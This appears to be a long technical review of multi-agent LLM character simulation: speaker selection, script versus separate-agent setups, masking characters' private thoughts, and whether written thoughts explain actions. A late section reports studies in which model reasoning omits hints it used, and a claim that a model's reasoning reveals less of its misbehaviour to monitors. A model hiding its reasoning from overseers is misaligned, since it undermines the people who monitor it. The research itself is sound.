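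5. *Participation.* The software compares the best rating with a threshold, which is higher if the turn belongs to someone else.

These are in-character thoughts with a practical function, because they determine whether the character speaks. (Whether they explain its behaviour is a separate question.) The score of a thought is

score = (Σₛ *s* · *p*(*s*)) · 1.02ᵏ

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the model gives the rating *s*, and *k* is the number of steps since the character last spoke. The longer a character stays silent, the easier it becomes for it to speak.

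Liu and colleagues argue that a central model cannot replace this process, because the reasons for speaking are mostly missing from the transcript. They asked models to name the next speaker in online group chats. GPT-4o was right 69.7% of the time after messages addressed to one person, but 12.1% of the time after messages addressed to everyone, about the same as guessing (12.7%).

That probably understates what a central model can do, because the models saw only the last five messages. Fukuda and colleagues found that next-speaker prediction improved with up to about 40 messages. Mori, Inoue and colleagues found in *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models* that recent models can infer a plausible next speaker from the words alone. When anyone could speak next, the models named one participant too often, but explaining the rules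 of turn-taking reduced this bias.

Liu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations, each with four characters and 15 turns. In half of them, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 predicted the next speaker, who then answered from a fixed persona. In the other half, the characters used Inner Thoughts. Ten people watched five pairs each and preferred Inner Thoughts 82% of the time. They rated it higher on all seven scales, with the clearest difference in how appropriate the turn-taking was. But the two systems differed in what the characters said as well as when they spoke, so the preference can't be attributed to self-selection alone.

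### Inner Thoughts in Werewolf

The characters in those conversations were chatting about hobbies and weekends and had nothing to hide. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, adapted the method to Werewolf, for a competition in which agents play in a live chat and may send at most four messages a day. A model rates each thought from 1.0 to 5.0 after weighing six criteria:

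- relevance to the current topic and phase of the game
- how naturally the thought fits into the conversation
- whether this is the right moment for it
- whether it gives the others information they can reason with
- whether it helps the agent's team to win
- the risk of contradicting earlier statements, attracting suspicion or leaking a secret.

Another call classifies the turn by who is expected to speak. If the last message called on the agent, the agent always speaks. If anyone may speak, it speaks when its best deliberate thought scores at least 4.0. If someone else should answer, it interrupts only when that score is at least 4.3. When no deliberate thought reaches the threshold, the software sometimes has the agent give a quick reaction instead.

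The baseline classified turns the same way but did not form or rate thoughts. It spoke with a probability of 0.3 on open turns and never interrupted. Ten raters watched 60 recorded five-player games, 30 with each system, and scored the dialogue from 1 to 7.

| Quality of the dialogue | Baseline | Adapted Inner Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human conversation | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Coherence | 4.2 | 4.5 |
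| Engagement | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Timing of speech and silence | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Initiative | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Adaptability | 4.0 | 4.3 |

None of the differences was statistically significant; engagement came closest (*p* = 0.121). Four raters preferred the baseline, three preferred the adapted version and three called it a tie.

With only ten raters, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The earlier positive result may also be weaker than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used a test that treats all ratings as independent, although each person gave several. Tanaka and colleagues averaged each person's ratings before testing, which is safer.

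The most frequent complaint about the adapted system was that characters ignored direct questions, even though the rule makes them answer. Tanaka and colleagues blame the delay from making five model calls per trigger, compared with two in the baseline. A simulation that waits for every call to finish should not have this problem.

### Ben decides whether to interrupt

Suppose the siblings use the Werewolf thresholds. Carla asks Ana which estate agent to phone in the morning, so the turn belongs to Ana. Ben's call produces three deliberate thoughts, with invented ratings:

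| Ben's thought | Rating |
|---|---|
| Offer to phone the agents himself | 4.4 |
| Press for a decision tonight | 4.1 |
| Complain about what agents charge | 3.2 |

The best rating is above 4.3, so Ben interrupts and offers to make the calls. If the model had rated that offer 4.2, because sudden helpfulness might look suspicious, he would have kept quiet and Ana would have named an agent. If Carla had asked the whole room the same question, a rating of 4.2 would have been enough for Ben to speak.

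A difference of 0.2 can thus determine whether Carla calls an agent who knows about the buyer. Tanaka and colleagues set their thresholds by trial and error, so anyone who reuses them should check whether slightly different values change the outcome.

The original method's correction for silence can matter just as much. Carla stays quiet with a thought rated 3.9, even on an open turn. After five steps of silence, the correction raises that rating to 3.9 × 1.02⁵ = 4.31, and she may interrupt.

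### Can models tell when to stay silent?

All these designs assume that a model can judge when its character should keep quiet. *Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 120,000 decision points from work meetings, the sitcom *Friends* and company earnings calls. After each utterance, a model decided whether a particular listener should speak. The correct answer was whatever that person did in the transcript.

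Without training for the task, the best of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of between 60.5% and 64.5% on the three datasets. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for speaking and for silence, so guessing gives 50%.) Most of the others were too eager to talk. Three people also judged 360 of the *Friends* cases, which allows a comparison by situation:

| What the listener did in *Friends* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-4B | Human average |
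|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered when addressed | 82.5% | 94.2% | 100.0% | 82.7% |
| Spoke without being addressed | 80.6% | 84.9% | 90.7% | 79.0% |
| Stayed silent as a bystander | 86.7% | 60.0% | 38.3% | 78.3% |
| Stayed silent though mentioned or involved | 34.1% | 18.7% | 6.0% | 27.7% |

Bhagtani and colleagues conclude that models fail at this task unless they are trained for it. Qwen3-4B's results fit that conclusion, since it almost never let an involved listener stay silent. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the human judges or better in every row. The low scores in the last row are partly due to the answer key, because a scriptwriter can give the next line to one character when another could just as well have spoken.

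The prompt may also have encouraged talking, because it listed nine situations that call for speech and only four that call for silence. Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy by up to 23 points, and some trained models outscored the human judges. Those models may be learning the habits of a particular script or meeting more than good judgement.

*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) studied when an AI assistant should speak in a group chat, using 216,799 examples from 16,000 LLM-written conversations. Without training for this task, Qwen3-4B spoke in 89.7% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, while the larger Qwen3-8B never spoke.

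Training mostly reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly interrupted in 73.1% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Fine-tuning cut this to 4.4%, but the model then missed 52.1% of the moments when it should have spoken. Reinforcement learning, with rewards that weighted the two errors differently, reduced the misses to 18.6% but raised wrong interruptions to 22.7%.

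A model with this training would play Ben poorly because the assistant in the data speaks one to three times in a conversation of at least 20 exchanges, and only when it has something useful to contribute. Ben is one of three people in a family argument, and much of what he wants to say is useful only to him.

### When everyone speaks, or nobody does

Characters that decide separately can all speak at once or all wait for someone else. Suppose four listeners each speak with a probability of 0.3, as on an open turn in the Werewolf baseline. If they decide at the same moment, nobody speaks 24% of the time (0.7⁴), exactly one speaks 41% of the time, and two or more speak 35% of the time. The best probability, 1/4, raises the chance of exactly one speaker to only 42%. Self-selection therefore needs some coordination between the characters.

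Bidding always produces one speaker, but this means the group can never fall silent. Even if everyone bids 0, the tie-break picks someone to talk. *Werewolf Arena* also doesn't limit how often a player can bid 4, and when everyone bids 4 at once, the choice of speaker is close to random.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), another Werewolf benchmark, uses bids from 0 to 10 and reduces the later influence of players who often bid high. A simple penalty of this kind would subtract half of a character's average past bid from their current bid. If Ben has averaged 8 and bids 8 again, he gets 8 − 4 = 4. Carla, who has averaged 2 and now bids 6, gets 6 − 1 = 5 and speaks. This discourages exaggeration but also penalizes a character who really has had five urgent reasons to speak in a row.

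To keep conversations from stalling, the Inner Thoughts systems prompt every agent to think again after ten seconds of silence. As a fallback in their experiment, Tanaka and colleagues treated the next turn as open if an agent's classifier gave the turn to someone else twice in a row.

The ten-second rule can make agents speak at the same time, because they all reach the limit together. Tanaka and colleagues therefore shifted each agent's timer by a random amount, typically about a second, but messages still collided. In one game, Shion asked George, the Werewolf, why he thought another player's claim was false. George posted a question to a third player 0.2 seconds later. The model call that produced George's message had started during the silence, so its input didn't include Shion's question, but the other players could easily have thought he was dodging it.

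One way to prevent this is to check for new messages just before posting and, if there are any, decide again whether to speak. Similarly, the chatbot that Liu and colleagues built for the workplace chat program Slack does not post while it has unread messages.

The remaining problem is a model that talks more than the rest. The 1/*n* prompt in *Time to Talk* and the limit of four messages a day both restrain it, but they also hide a real difference between models. If one actor model makes Ben talk so much that he accidentally reveals the deposit, an experimenter testing how well each model keeps secrets should see that happen, but a strict message limit might prevent it.

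## One model writing every part compared with separate agents

The speaker-selection methods described so far all give each turn its own model call. A researcher can instead ask one model to write the whole conversation in a single call, with no selector. But the model then has Ben's secret in its prompt while it writes Carla's lines.

Three arrangements need separate names:

- In *script* mode, one call receives the scene *S* and everyone's private motives *m*, and returns the finished conversation.
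- In *agents* mode, each message comes from a separate call, which receives *S*, the character's own motive *m*ₓ and its view of the history *V*ₓ(*H*). The house sale works this way.
- In *mind-readers* mode, the calls are also separate, but each one receives everyone's motives.

Only agents mode creates information asymmetry, so Ben's motive can affect Carla's next line only through what he has said and done. In the other two modes, his motive can affect her line directly.

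Suppose that after turn 3, Carla asks Ben whether he has already been talking to a buyer. The transcript would look the same in all three modes, but the question would show different things about the model. In agents mode, the actor model's only clues were Ben's hurry and the chair in front of the desk, so the question is some evidence that it can infer a hidden motive. In mind-readers mode, the deposit was in Carla's prompt, so the question shows at most that the model can use a fact it was given. In script mode, the same call also writes Ben's answer, so Carla may ask only because a confrontation suits the scene.

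### The Sotopia experiment

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared the three arrangements in Sotopia, a framework with 90 social scenes and 40 characters. Each scene has two characters, who share a description of the situation but have private goals. In one scene, a seller offers an antique chair for $100, and the buyer's goal is to get it for $80. In another, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a mutual friend. The characters also have jobs, personalities and secrets. At each turn, they can speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave.

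The researchers ran 450 conversations for each model and arrangement, using five pairs of characters per scene. GPT-4 then used one of several Sotopia scales to score how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

| Arrangement | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mind-readers | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Script | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Agents mode scored significantly lower than the other two. Mind-readers mode helps to explain why, because it adds the missing knowledge but keeps the separate calls. It closed about a third of the gap for GPT-3.5 (0.50 of 1.49 points) and almost nine-tenths for Mixtral (0.81 of 0.91). When the characters had only names and no background, the shares were 47% and 61%, so they are rather unstable.

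In the party scene, Donovan and Benjamin have five friends each, and only Jacob is on both lists. In the script, one model that knows both lists writes both parts, and Donovan asks almost at once whether Benjamin knows Jacob. A guest who picked a name at random from his own list would start with Jacob one time in five. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the conversations between separate agents. Mind-readers, separate agents that can see each other's private information, scored about as well as scripts in these scenes, which suggests that this knowledge is the cause.

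In bargaining, scripts written by one model ended in a sale 94% of the time, while separate agents reached one only 30% of the time, often because a character walked away when a deal looked unlikely. Mind-readers, agents that knew the other side's target price, also scored significantly below scripts here, so that knowledge was not enough to match the scripts.

Nine graduate students compared scripts with agent conversations, giving 30 judgements per comparison, and found the scripts substantially more natural. In the script for a road-trip scene, the tired driver yawns and her friend notices, while the separate agents exchange long, polite paragraphs about how tired the driver must be.

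Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts from new scenes and ran it in agents mode again. Its goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and its messages became shorter. The students no longer clearly preferred the scripts (*p* = 0.07), although a real difference could easily go undetected with only 30 judgements. The deal rate rose from 30% to 93%, but the model barely improved at finding the mutual friend. In one run, Donovan opens by asking about Chris and later asks about Demetrius, but Benjamin knows neither. The model had learned to name a friend early, but in agents mode it lacked the knowledge that made this work in the scripts.

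### Does shared knowledge inflate social skill?

The argument that it does has five steps:

1. People usually cannot see each other's goals, so part of social skill is finding them out or coping without them.
2. A single writer has both characters' goals in its prompt.
3. It uses them, which lets the characters succeed without finding anything out.
4. The judge model scores the success, however the characters achieved it.
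5. A high score in script mode therefore overstates how well the model would do with one character's information.

The first two steps are true of these scenes by design, and a goal score works as step 4 describes. Step 3 is well supported in the party scenes but much less so in bargaining, where shared knowledge alone did not produce the scripts' results. A likely reason is that a model asked for a script tends to write a story with a satisfying ending.

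The prompts also differed in ways unrelated to knowledge. Separate agents and mind-readers received a list of reasons to leave, including discomfort, boredom and lost patience. The script prompt allowed characters to leave but gave no such reasons. Some of the 64-point difference in deals may come from that list.

Script mode also uses the third person, while agents play their characters in the first person. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) show in *ODD+LLM* that this difference can greatly change the outcome. They rebuilt a game in which 24 agents try to settle on one of two letters. The agents settled on the letter they favoured individually in 7 of 20 runs when the model answered as an outside observer predicting a player's choice, and in all 20 when it answered as the player.

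The example prompt that Zhou and colleagues print for a separate agent, Donovan, lists Benjamin's goal as "Unknown" but includes Benjamin's secret, that he descends from an oil tycoon. If the actual runs used the same format, the separate agents knew more than they should have, which would make the measured gap too small.

Step 5 therefore holds as a warning, because a model's success at writing every part of a script is poor evidence of what it can do when it plays only one side. This does not mean that agents mode measures the model's true ability. The experiment also had no human bargainers, so we can't tell from it whether 30% or 94% is closer to what people would do.

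### What a deal rate measures

A character who accepts every offer has a perfect deal rate. If a seller will not go below $90 and a buyer cannot pay more than $80, the right result is no deal. If the seller would take $70 and the buyer would pay $100, nearly any competent pair should agree, and a more skilled buyer should get a price closer to $70.

Zhou and colleagues think the fine-tuned model mainly learned to be agreeable. That fits its lack of progress in the party scenes, but only the prices could show whether it also bargained better.

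In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They built 40 negotiations in which they knew each side's hidden priorities and every efficient deal, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. They found that the 160 pairs of separate agents were "socially fluent and economically poor".

Separate agents can also be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers gave all their information up front and rarely pushed back when the service agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, and the service agent succeeded more often than with people.

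### Does the gap persist in newer models?

There appears to be no published rerun of all three arrangements with models from 2025 or 2026. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a comparison on Sotopia scenes that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The judge model gave script mode 8.87 for goal completion and separate agents 6.54, a wider gap than with GPT-3.5. The paper's "script" was a dialogue agent with access to both profiles, so it may have been closer to mind-readers mode. In one conversation, Kai mentions only "a personal situation", yet Chen replies that family comes first.

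Human raters saw a much smaller gap. The 22 raters scored goal achievement at 3.82 out of 5 for script mode and 3.76 for separate agents, so a good part of the larger gap may come from the judge model. They still preferred the scripts overall, by 40.5% of votes to 23.5%.

The other 36.0% went to a system in which each agent first infers what its partner wants and then picks the best of several candidate replies. Its goal score of 7.92 closed more than half of the gap without revealing anyone's secrets. *Social World Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit for newer models, including o3 and GPT-4.1. In 100 simulated conversations from a hard subset of Sotopia, giving an agent a prediction of the social situation improved results for most pairings of agent and predicting model.

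Agents that lack each other's knowledge often decide badly even when they have nothing to hide. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of agents 65 decisions in which the shared facts favoured a wrong option. To find the right option, the agents had to combine facts that were each known to only one of them. Across 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% when every agent had to state all its facts at the start, so the agents could use the facts but had not been bringing them up.

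Human groups have this problem too. On three of the tasks, they scored 38.5% after discussion, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts. A realistic simulation should therefore show some gap between the two conditions, but a smaller one than GPT-4.1's.

Writing everything in one call has an effect of its own. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had models continue real meetings and debates for 30 turns. The information stayed the same, and only the number of turns per call changed. A judge model rated how collaborative each conversation was, from 1 to 10:

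| Source of the 30 turns | One turn per call | All 30 turns in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

The real continuations scored 5.7. Generating the whole conversation in a single call makes the simulated people more cooperative, but most of the excess cooperation remains when the model writes one turn at a time.

### Are separate agents more like people?

*Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2024) found that separate agents matched human play in the ultimatum game more often than one model writing both players. In this game, one player proposes how to split a dollar, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. GPT-4 played greedy and fair characters in runs of five rounds. Separate agents fitted the patterns of human play in 87.5% of 40 runs, compared with 50% for the single model.

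In one script written by a single model, two fair players plan for an even split and repeat it five times. In a run with separate agents, the proposer offers 40 cents after the receiver has accepted three offers of 50 cents. The receiver, who has privately set a minimum of 40 cents, accepts. Bargaining under uncertainty might well go this way, but the separate agents also had software for memory and planning, which could explain some of their advantage.

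In counselling conversations, however, one model writing both sides came closer than separate agents to the real rate of positive endings. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the person seeking help ended in a positive mood in 67.3% of real peer-support chats, 60.8% of conversations written by one model, and only 19.5% of those written by separate patient and counsellor agents. In 43.7% of the separate-agent conversations, the patient's mood stayed negative, neutral or positive throughout. Another dataset made with separate agents had 84.2% positive endings, so the choice between one model and separate agents does not alone determine how conversations end.

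The single model wrote more realistic endings, but not because its exchanges were more realistic. In all eight synthetic datasets, the counsellor's emotion predicted the patient's next state less well than it did in the real chats. Where the counsellor's strategy did seem to affect the patient, Gong and colleagues attributed this partly to one model having planned both sides.

### When a single writer is the better choice

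Joint authorship helps a Dramatist, who wants a good story. A writer who knows about the deposit can have Carla reach for the drawer just as Ben runs out of excuses. Sreedhar and Chilton also note that full context may make a story more coherent. Raters in two of these experiments preferred the scripts.

In a Dramatist setup, one model can also know all the secrets but write only one turn per call. This takes more calls than writing the whole conversation at once, but it leaves room for friction between characters and may give better control. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (2025) reports that models followed the requirements set for a group conversation more consistently when they wrote it turn by turn.

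Scripts are riskier as training data. They can teach a model to write shorter, more natural messages, but they also contain characters who act on things they could not know.

### Simulation cards

To judge a transcript, readers need to know whether one model or separate agents wrote it, but papers often leave this out. *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulates a small town whose residents plan their days and talk to each other, did not report it. Zhou and colleagues found in its code that the first version wrote conversations with a single model, much like script mode, and that a later version used a different function.

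In their 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues propose that researchers publish a simulation card, a short form that covers:

- whether the simulation uses one agent or several, and what information they lack about each other
- the type of agent, the platform and any human participants
- the intended use and the measures that suit it
- ethical considerations and known weaknesses.

For scenes with secrets, the entry on information should list each fact and which models receive it. For the house sale, it would record that only Ben's calls include the deposit, that Ben's and the environment model's calls include the receipt's location, and that the selector receives neither fact.

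ODD+LLM, the later standard from Downes and colleagues, calls for much more detail. It extends a common template for describing agent-based models to cover what goes into each model call, the exact fixed text of the prompt and how the software turns the output into an action. None of the 28 published simulations they reviewed fully specified its main model call. A simulation card could truthfully describe Donovan and Benjamin as separate agents with private information, but readers would need the full prompt to see that Donovan's prompt includes the oil tycoon.

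## Hidden motives, private thoughts and what they explain

Ben's full prompt contains several kinds of private text. Papers tend to call all of it the character's inner state, but it comes from different sources, and only some of it can change while the scene runs.

| Private text | Who writes it | Who can read it | Does it change during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private motive | The designer, or a model that prepares the scene | The calls that play this character | Usually not |
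| Private memory | The software, from what the character has witnessed and thought | The calls that play this character | It grows, and may lose old entries |
| In-character thought | The actor model, in the character's voice | This character's later calls | Each turn adds a new one |
| Model reasoning | The actor model, as the model | Usually no later call | Each call starts afresh |

The researcher can read everything except model reasoning that the provider keeps back.

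In CoSER, a language model wrote each character's motive, a description in under 100 words of their mental and emotional state at the start of the scene. The text doesn't change during the scene. If Ana finds the receipt at turn 12 of the house sale, Ben's prompt will still include his wish that the deposit never come up, and the actor model has to infer from the history that it is too late. The CoSER prompt also puts the motive under the heading "Your Inner Thoughts", which makes it easy to confuse with the thoughts the character produces at each turn.

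In-character thoughts and model reasoning are even easier to mix up, because the same model can write both in one call. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) includes an example from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. A user wanted to role-play a pair of supervillains with R1 and asked for in-character thoughts. R1's reasoning discussed what the user seemed to want, chose a mad scientist called Dr. Oblivion as a contrast to the user's villain, and included a plan to close with a question inviting the user to join in. These were not Dr. Oblivion's thoughts, since the character would not know about a user.

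Some developers use this kind of reasoning as the character's thought. According to *Thinking in Character*, the model then tends to stray from its role, and the reasoning turns formal and rigid. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) suggests fitting the reasoning to the role, so that a historical figure would think with the knowledge and biases of their own era. That may well improve the acting, but the same text then serves as both the model's reasoning and the character's thought. The thoughts that Tanaka and colleagues use to time speech in Werewolf also mix the two, since each is a short plan for an utterance, such as falsely claiming to be the Seer to protect the Werewolf.

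### Masking the thoughts

Masking means keeping one character's private text out of the other characters' prompts. For Ben's message at turn 5, it works like this:

1. The prompt tells the actor model how to mark each part of the message, for instance with CoSER's square and round brackets.
2. A parser splits the reply into thought, action and speech.
3. The software stores the parts and records who may read each one.
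4. Before every later call, the software builds the history for the character whose turn it is. Carla's leaves out Ben's thought that the key is right here.

The Werewolf software in *Game Arena* uses separate fields instead of brackets. The model returns a structured object with a private reasoning field and a public action field for the chat message, vote or use of a special power. Each event lists the players who may see it, and a central component sends it only to them. A player's memory log also keeps the player's earlier reasoning, so a Werewolf can follow a plan over several days. If the log becomes too long for the model, the software keeps the latest 75% and tries again, so a Werewolf may lose its reason for an early lie while the lie still affects the game.

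Separate fields are safer than brackets because the parser doesn't have to find the thought inside a paragraph. With either format, the model can still put the text in the wrong place.

### How masking fails

Two of the transcripts that Wang and colleagues print contain such errors, both from Cersei's walk of penance. The other errors in this list are easy to produce in any similar system.

- **A thought in action brackets.** GPT-4o's Cersei has an "action" in which she reminds herself of her children and her house. Under CoSER's rules, the priestesses and the crowd can see it.
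- **Only the label in brackets.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the words "Crowd Member's Thought" in square brackets and wrote the thought itself after them, where it counts as speech.
- **An open bracket.** A parser that looks for complete pairs finds no thought and passes on the whole message. A parser that deletes everything after the opening bracket can remove Ben's speech as well, so that he seems to say nothing.
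- **A shared summary.** Long runs often replace old messages with a summary. If a model writes one summary for everybody from the full record, Ben's thought at turn 5 can come back as "Ben is hiding the key".
- **A shared memory store.** A search for "key" on Carla's turn can return Ben's memory of pocketing it, unless the store filters entries by owner.
- **Too much masking.** If the software removes every thought from every history, Ben loses his own plans and has to invent new ones each turn.

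A simple check is to give Ben's buyer an invented surname, write it only in Ben's motive, and search every prompt sent to his sisters for it. If the name appears before Ben has said it aloud, the masking has failed. Whether Ben says it aloud depends on the actor model. The search won't catch a summary that mentions "a secret buyer" without the name, so someone should also read the summaries. When a message does not parse, the software should request a new one rather than pass on the raw text.

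### What thoughts and motives add in CoSER

To test whether thoughts and motives, which take extra work, improve the acting, Wang and colleagues removed one or the other from their 200 scenes. The scores are averages over the judge model's four scales, out of 100. GPT-4o's score fell from 59.95 to 56.89 without thoughts and to 56.34 without motives. The table gives the change in points for each model.

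| Actor model | Score with both | Change without thoughts | Change without motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.95 | −3.06 | −3.61 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 57.06 | −5.11 | −2.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.49 | −2.37 | −3.00 |
| CoSER 70B | 59.06 | −1.74 | −1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.99 | −1.02 | −3.36 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.45 | −1.80 | +0.36 |

CoSER 8B scored slightly higher without motives (56.81) than with them (56.45), although Wang and colleagues describe the improvement from motives as consistent across all models. Its standard score varied by ±0.56 over three runs, so the motives probably made no difference to this model. Another small exception is the 8B model that the team trained on dialogue without thoughts, which scored 54.25 when it wrote thoughts in the test and 54.38 when it did not.

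Training on characters' thoughts also seems to help. CoSER 8B scored 69.54% on LifeChoice, a multiple-choice test about decisions that characters make in novels, but only 59.92% when the thoughts were removed from its training data. CoSER 70B lost only 0.29 points.

The judge model never saw the thoughts, so GPT-4o's loss of 3.06 points must come from what its characters said and did. This is decent evidence that writing thoughts changes visible behaviour, but the characters did not necessarily make better decisions. The judge's instructions penalise characters who voice all their thoughts and feelings, and a bracket for thoughts gives the model somewhere else to put them. Ben could make the same choices with and without thoughts and still score higher with them, because he would no longer explain himself aloud.

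### Thoughts compared with a novelist's

*Guess What I am Thinking* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can infer characters' thoughts. Its benchmark, ROLETHINK, is drawn from *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The gold set has 405 passages that break off where the book gives a character's thought, and the model has to supply it. In one passage, Cersei asks the nobleman Ned Stark whether he loves his children. In the book, he then wonders what he would do if another child threatened their lives. The silver set has 211 passages in which the book gives no thought, so the reference answers come from character analyses on fan websites.

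Human raters scored each generated thought from 1 to 5 on how much of the reference it covered. With only a short description of the character, Claude 3.5 scored 2.5 on the gold set and 3.7 on the silver set. With MIRROR, a method that looks up relevant memories, predicts how others will react and then summarises the results as a thought, it scored 3.2 and 4.4. The gold scores are not impressive, given that the models had probably seen these famous books in training.

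Three literature experts also read 100 thoughts from each method. They found the generated thoughts more logical than the references but less emotionally complex. The generated thoughts conveyed anger and fear better than conflicted loyalty or suppressed guilt, which suggests that a character like Ben may be hard to simulate well.

Writing thoughts improved later decisions too. On LifeChoice, Claude 3.5 was right 58.09% of the time without thoughts and 64.39% of the time with MIRROR. But removing only the memory lookup from the method reduced accuracy to 55.29%, lower than with no thoughts. Much of the benefit may come from the retrieved facts.

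Xu and colleagues also say that the thoughts provide "clear explanation chains for model behaviors". This is a much stronger claim than saying that thoughts raise scores, and neither the ratings nor the LifeChoice results test it.

### Does a thought show why the character acted?

At turn 2, Ben thinks that nobody will have to hear about the deposit once they agree, and he urges his sisters to sell tonight. The thought reads like the reason for the speech, but it can only be the reason if it comes first, because a language model writes from left to right. Sometimes the thought comes after the speech. In the CoSER transcript, GPT-4o's Cersei declares that she is a lioness and will rise again, and only then thinks about enduring her humiliation. That thought can't have influenced the declaration, though it may influence her next message.

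*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives three more conditions, which were written for model reasoning but also fit Ben. Let *P* be his prompt, *C* his thought and *A* what he then says and does.

- *Sufficiency:* the thought largely determines the message, so the uncertainty *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- *Completeness:* once the thought is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the message, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
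- *Necessity:* changing the thought would change the message.

A thought can meet one condition and fail the others. Ben's thought at turn 2 meets the sufficiency condition fairly well, since a reader could guess from it that he will push for a quick sale. Its completeness is more doubtful, because his motive also includes wanting agreement tonight and is in the prompt for every one of his turns. The model can base the speech directly on the motive, without using the thought. A reader cannot judge necessity from a transcript, because it depends on what Ben would have said after a different thought.

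Role-playing research mostly checks whether a character's thoughts match its behaviour. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026), which simulates people looking at online advertisements, has a judge model predict the person's action from the thought alone and rate how well the prediction fits. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) grades whether a character's perceptions, feelings and planned actions form a logical chain. These are useful tests of writing quality, but a thought invented to justify the action could pass both.

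Training alone can produce such a match between a character's thoughts and lines. In CoSER, the extracting model was instructed to fill in missing thoughts by working out what lay behind speech and actions already in the book. *CogDual* (2025) asks a model to write a character's reasoning with a focus on how it influences the next response. An actor model trained on examples like these learns to write thoughts that suit the next line, whether or not the line depends on them.

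### Evidence from model reasoning

Researchers have tested cause and effect more directly in model reasoning. The results are mixed.

One way to test whether a model's reasoning is honest is to put a hint in a question and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Jia and colleagues found higher rates of 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The honesty of the reasoning depends on the model and the test.

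Jia and Mu took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. When the error was in words rather than numbers, the model reached a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. In the other cases, it ignored or corrected the error. The written steps therefore had little influence on the answers to easy problems.

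Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found a stronger link. The models followed a chain of facts about made-up names, writing down each step. The researchers ran each problem again with one fact changed, copied the model's internal activity at the affected step into the original run, and checked whether the answer changed to the one the new fact implied. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed this way for 76.9% of the steps. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it did so for 54.8%, and for only 29.7% on the longest chains. Editing the written step instead gave 88.2% for Qwen3-4B, so this easier test overstates the effect.

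These findings are compatible, because a model needs its earlier steps to look up six facts in a row but can often do a simple sum without them. Most of Ben's lines are probably closer to the simple sum. His motive, his sister's question and a little common sense are enough for the model to produce "we should sell tonight", whether or not it writes a private thought first.

Written reasoning can be informative even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Such monitoring may be getting harder, since the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

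In-character thoughts are even further removed from what causes a character's speech, because the prompt asks for them as part of the performance. If a reasoning model first decides that Ben should look torn but keep pushing, that decision produces both his guilty thought and his pushy speech. The speech does not depend on the thought, even though the thought comes first and matches the scene.

### Explaining Ben within the story

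In one sense, Ben's motives do explain what he does. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) considers two people playing a Ruthless Queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons. Each player reacts to what the Queen seems to want, and the exchange would make no sense without her wishes and beliefs. Similarly, Carla walks round Ben's chair because he seems to be guarding the desk.

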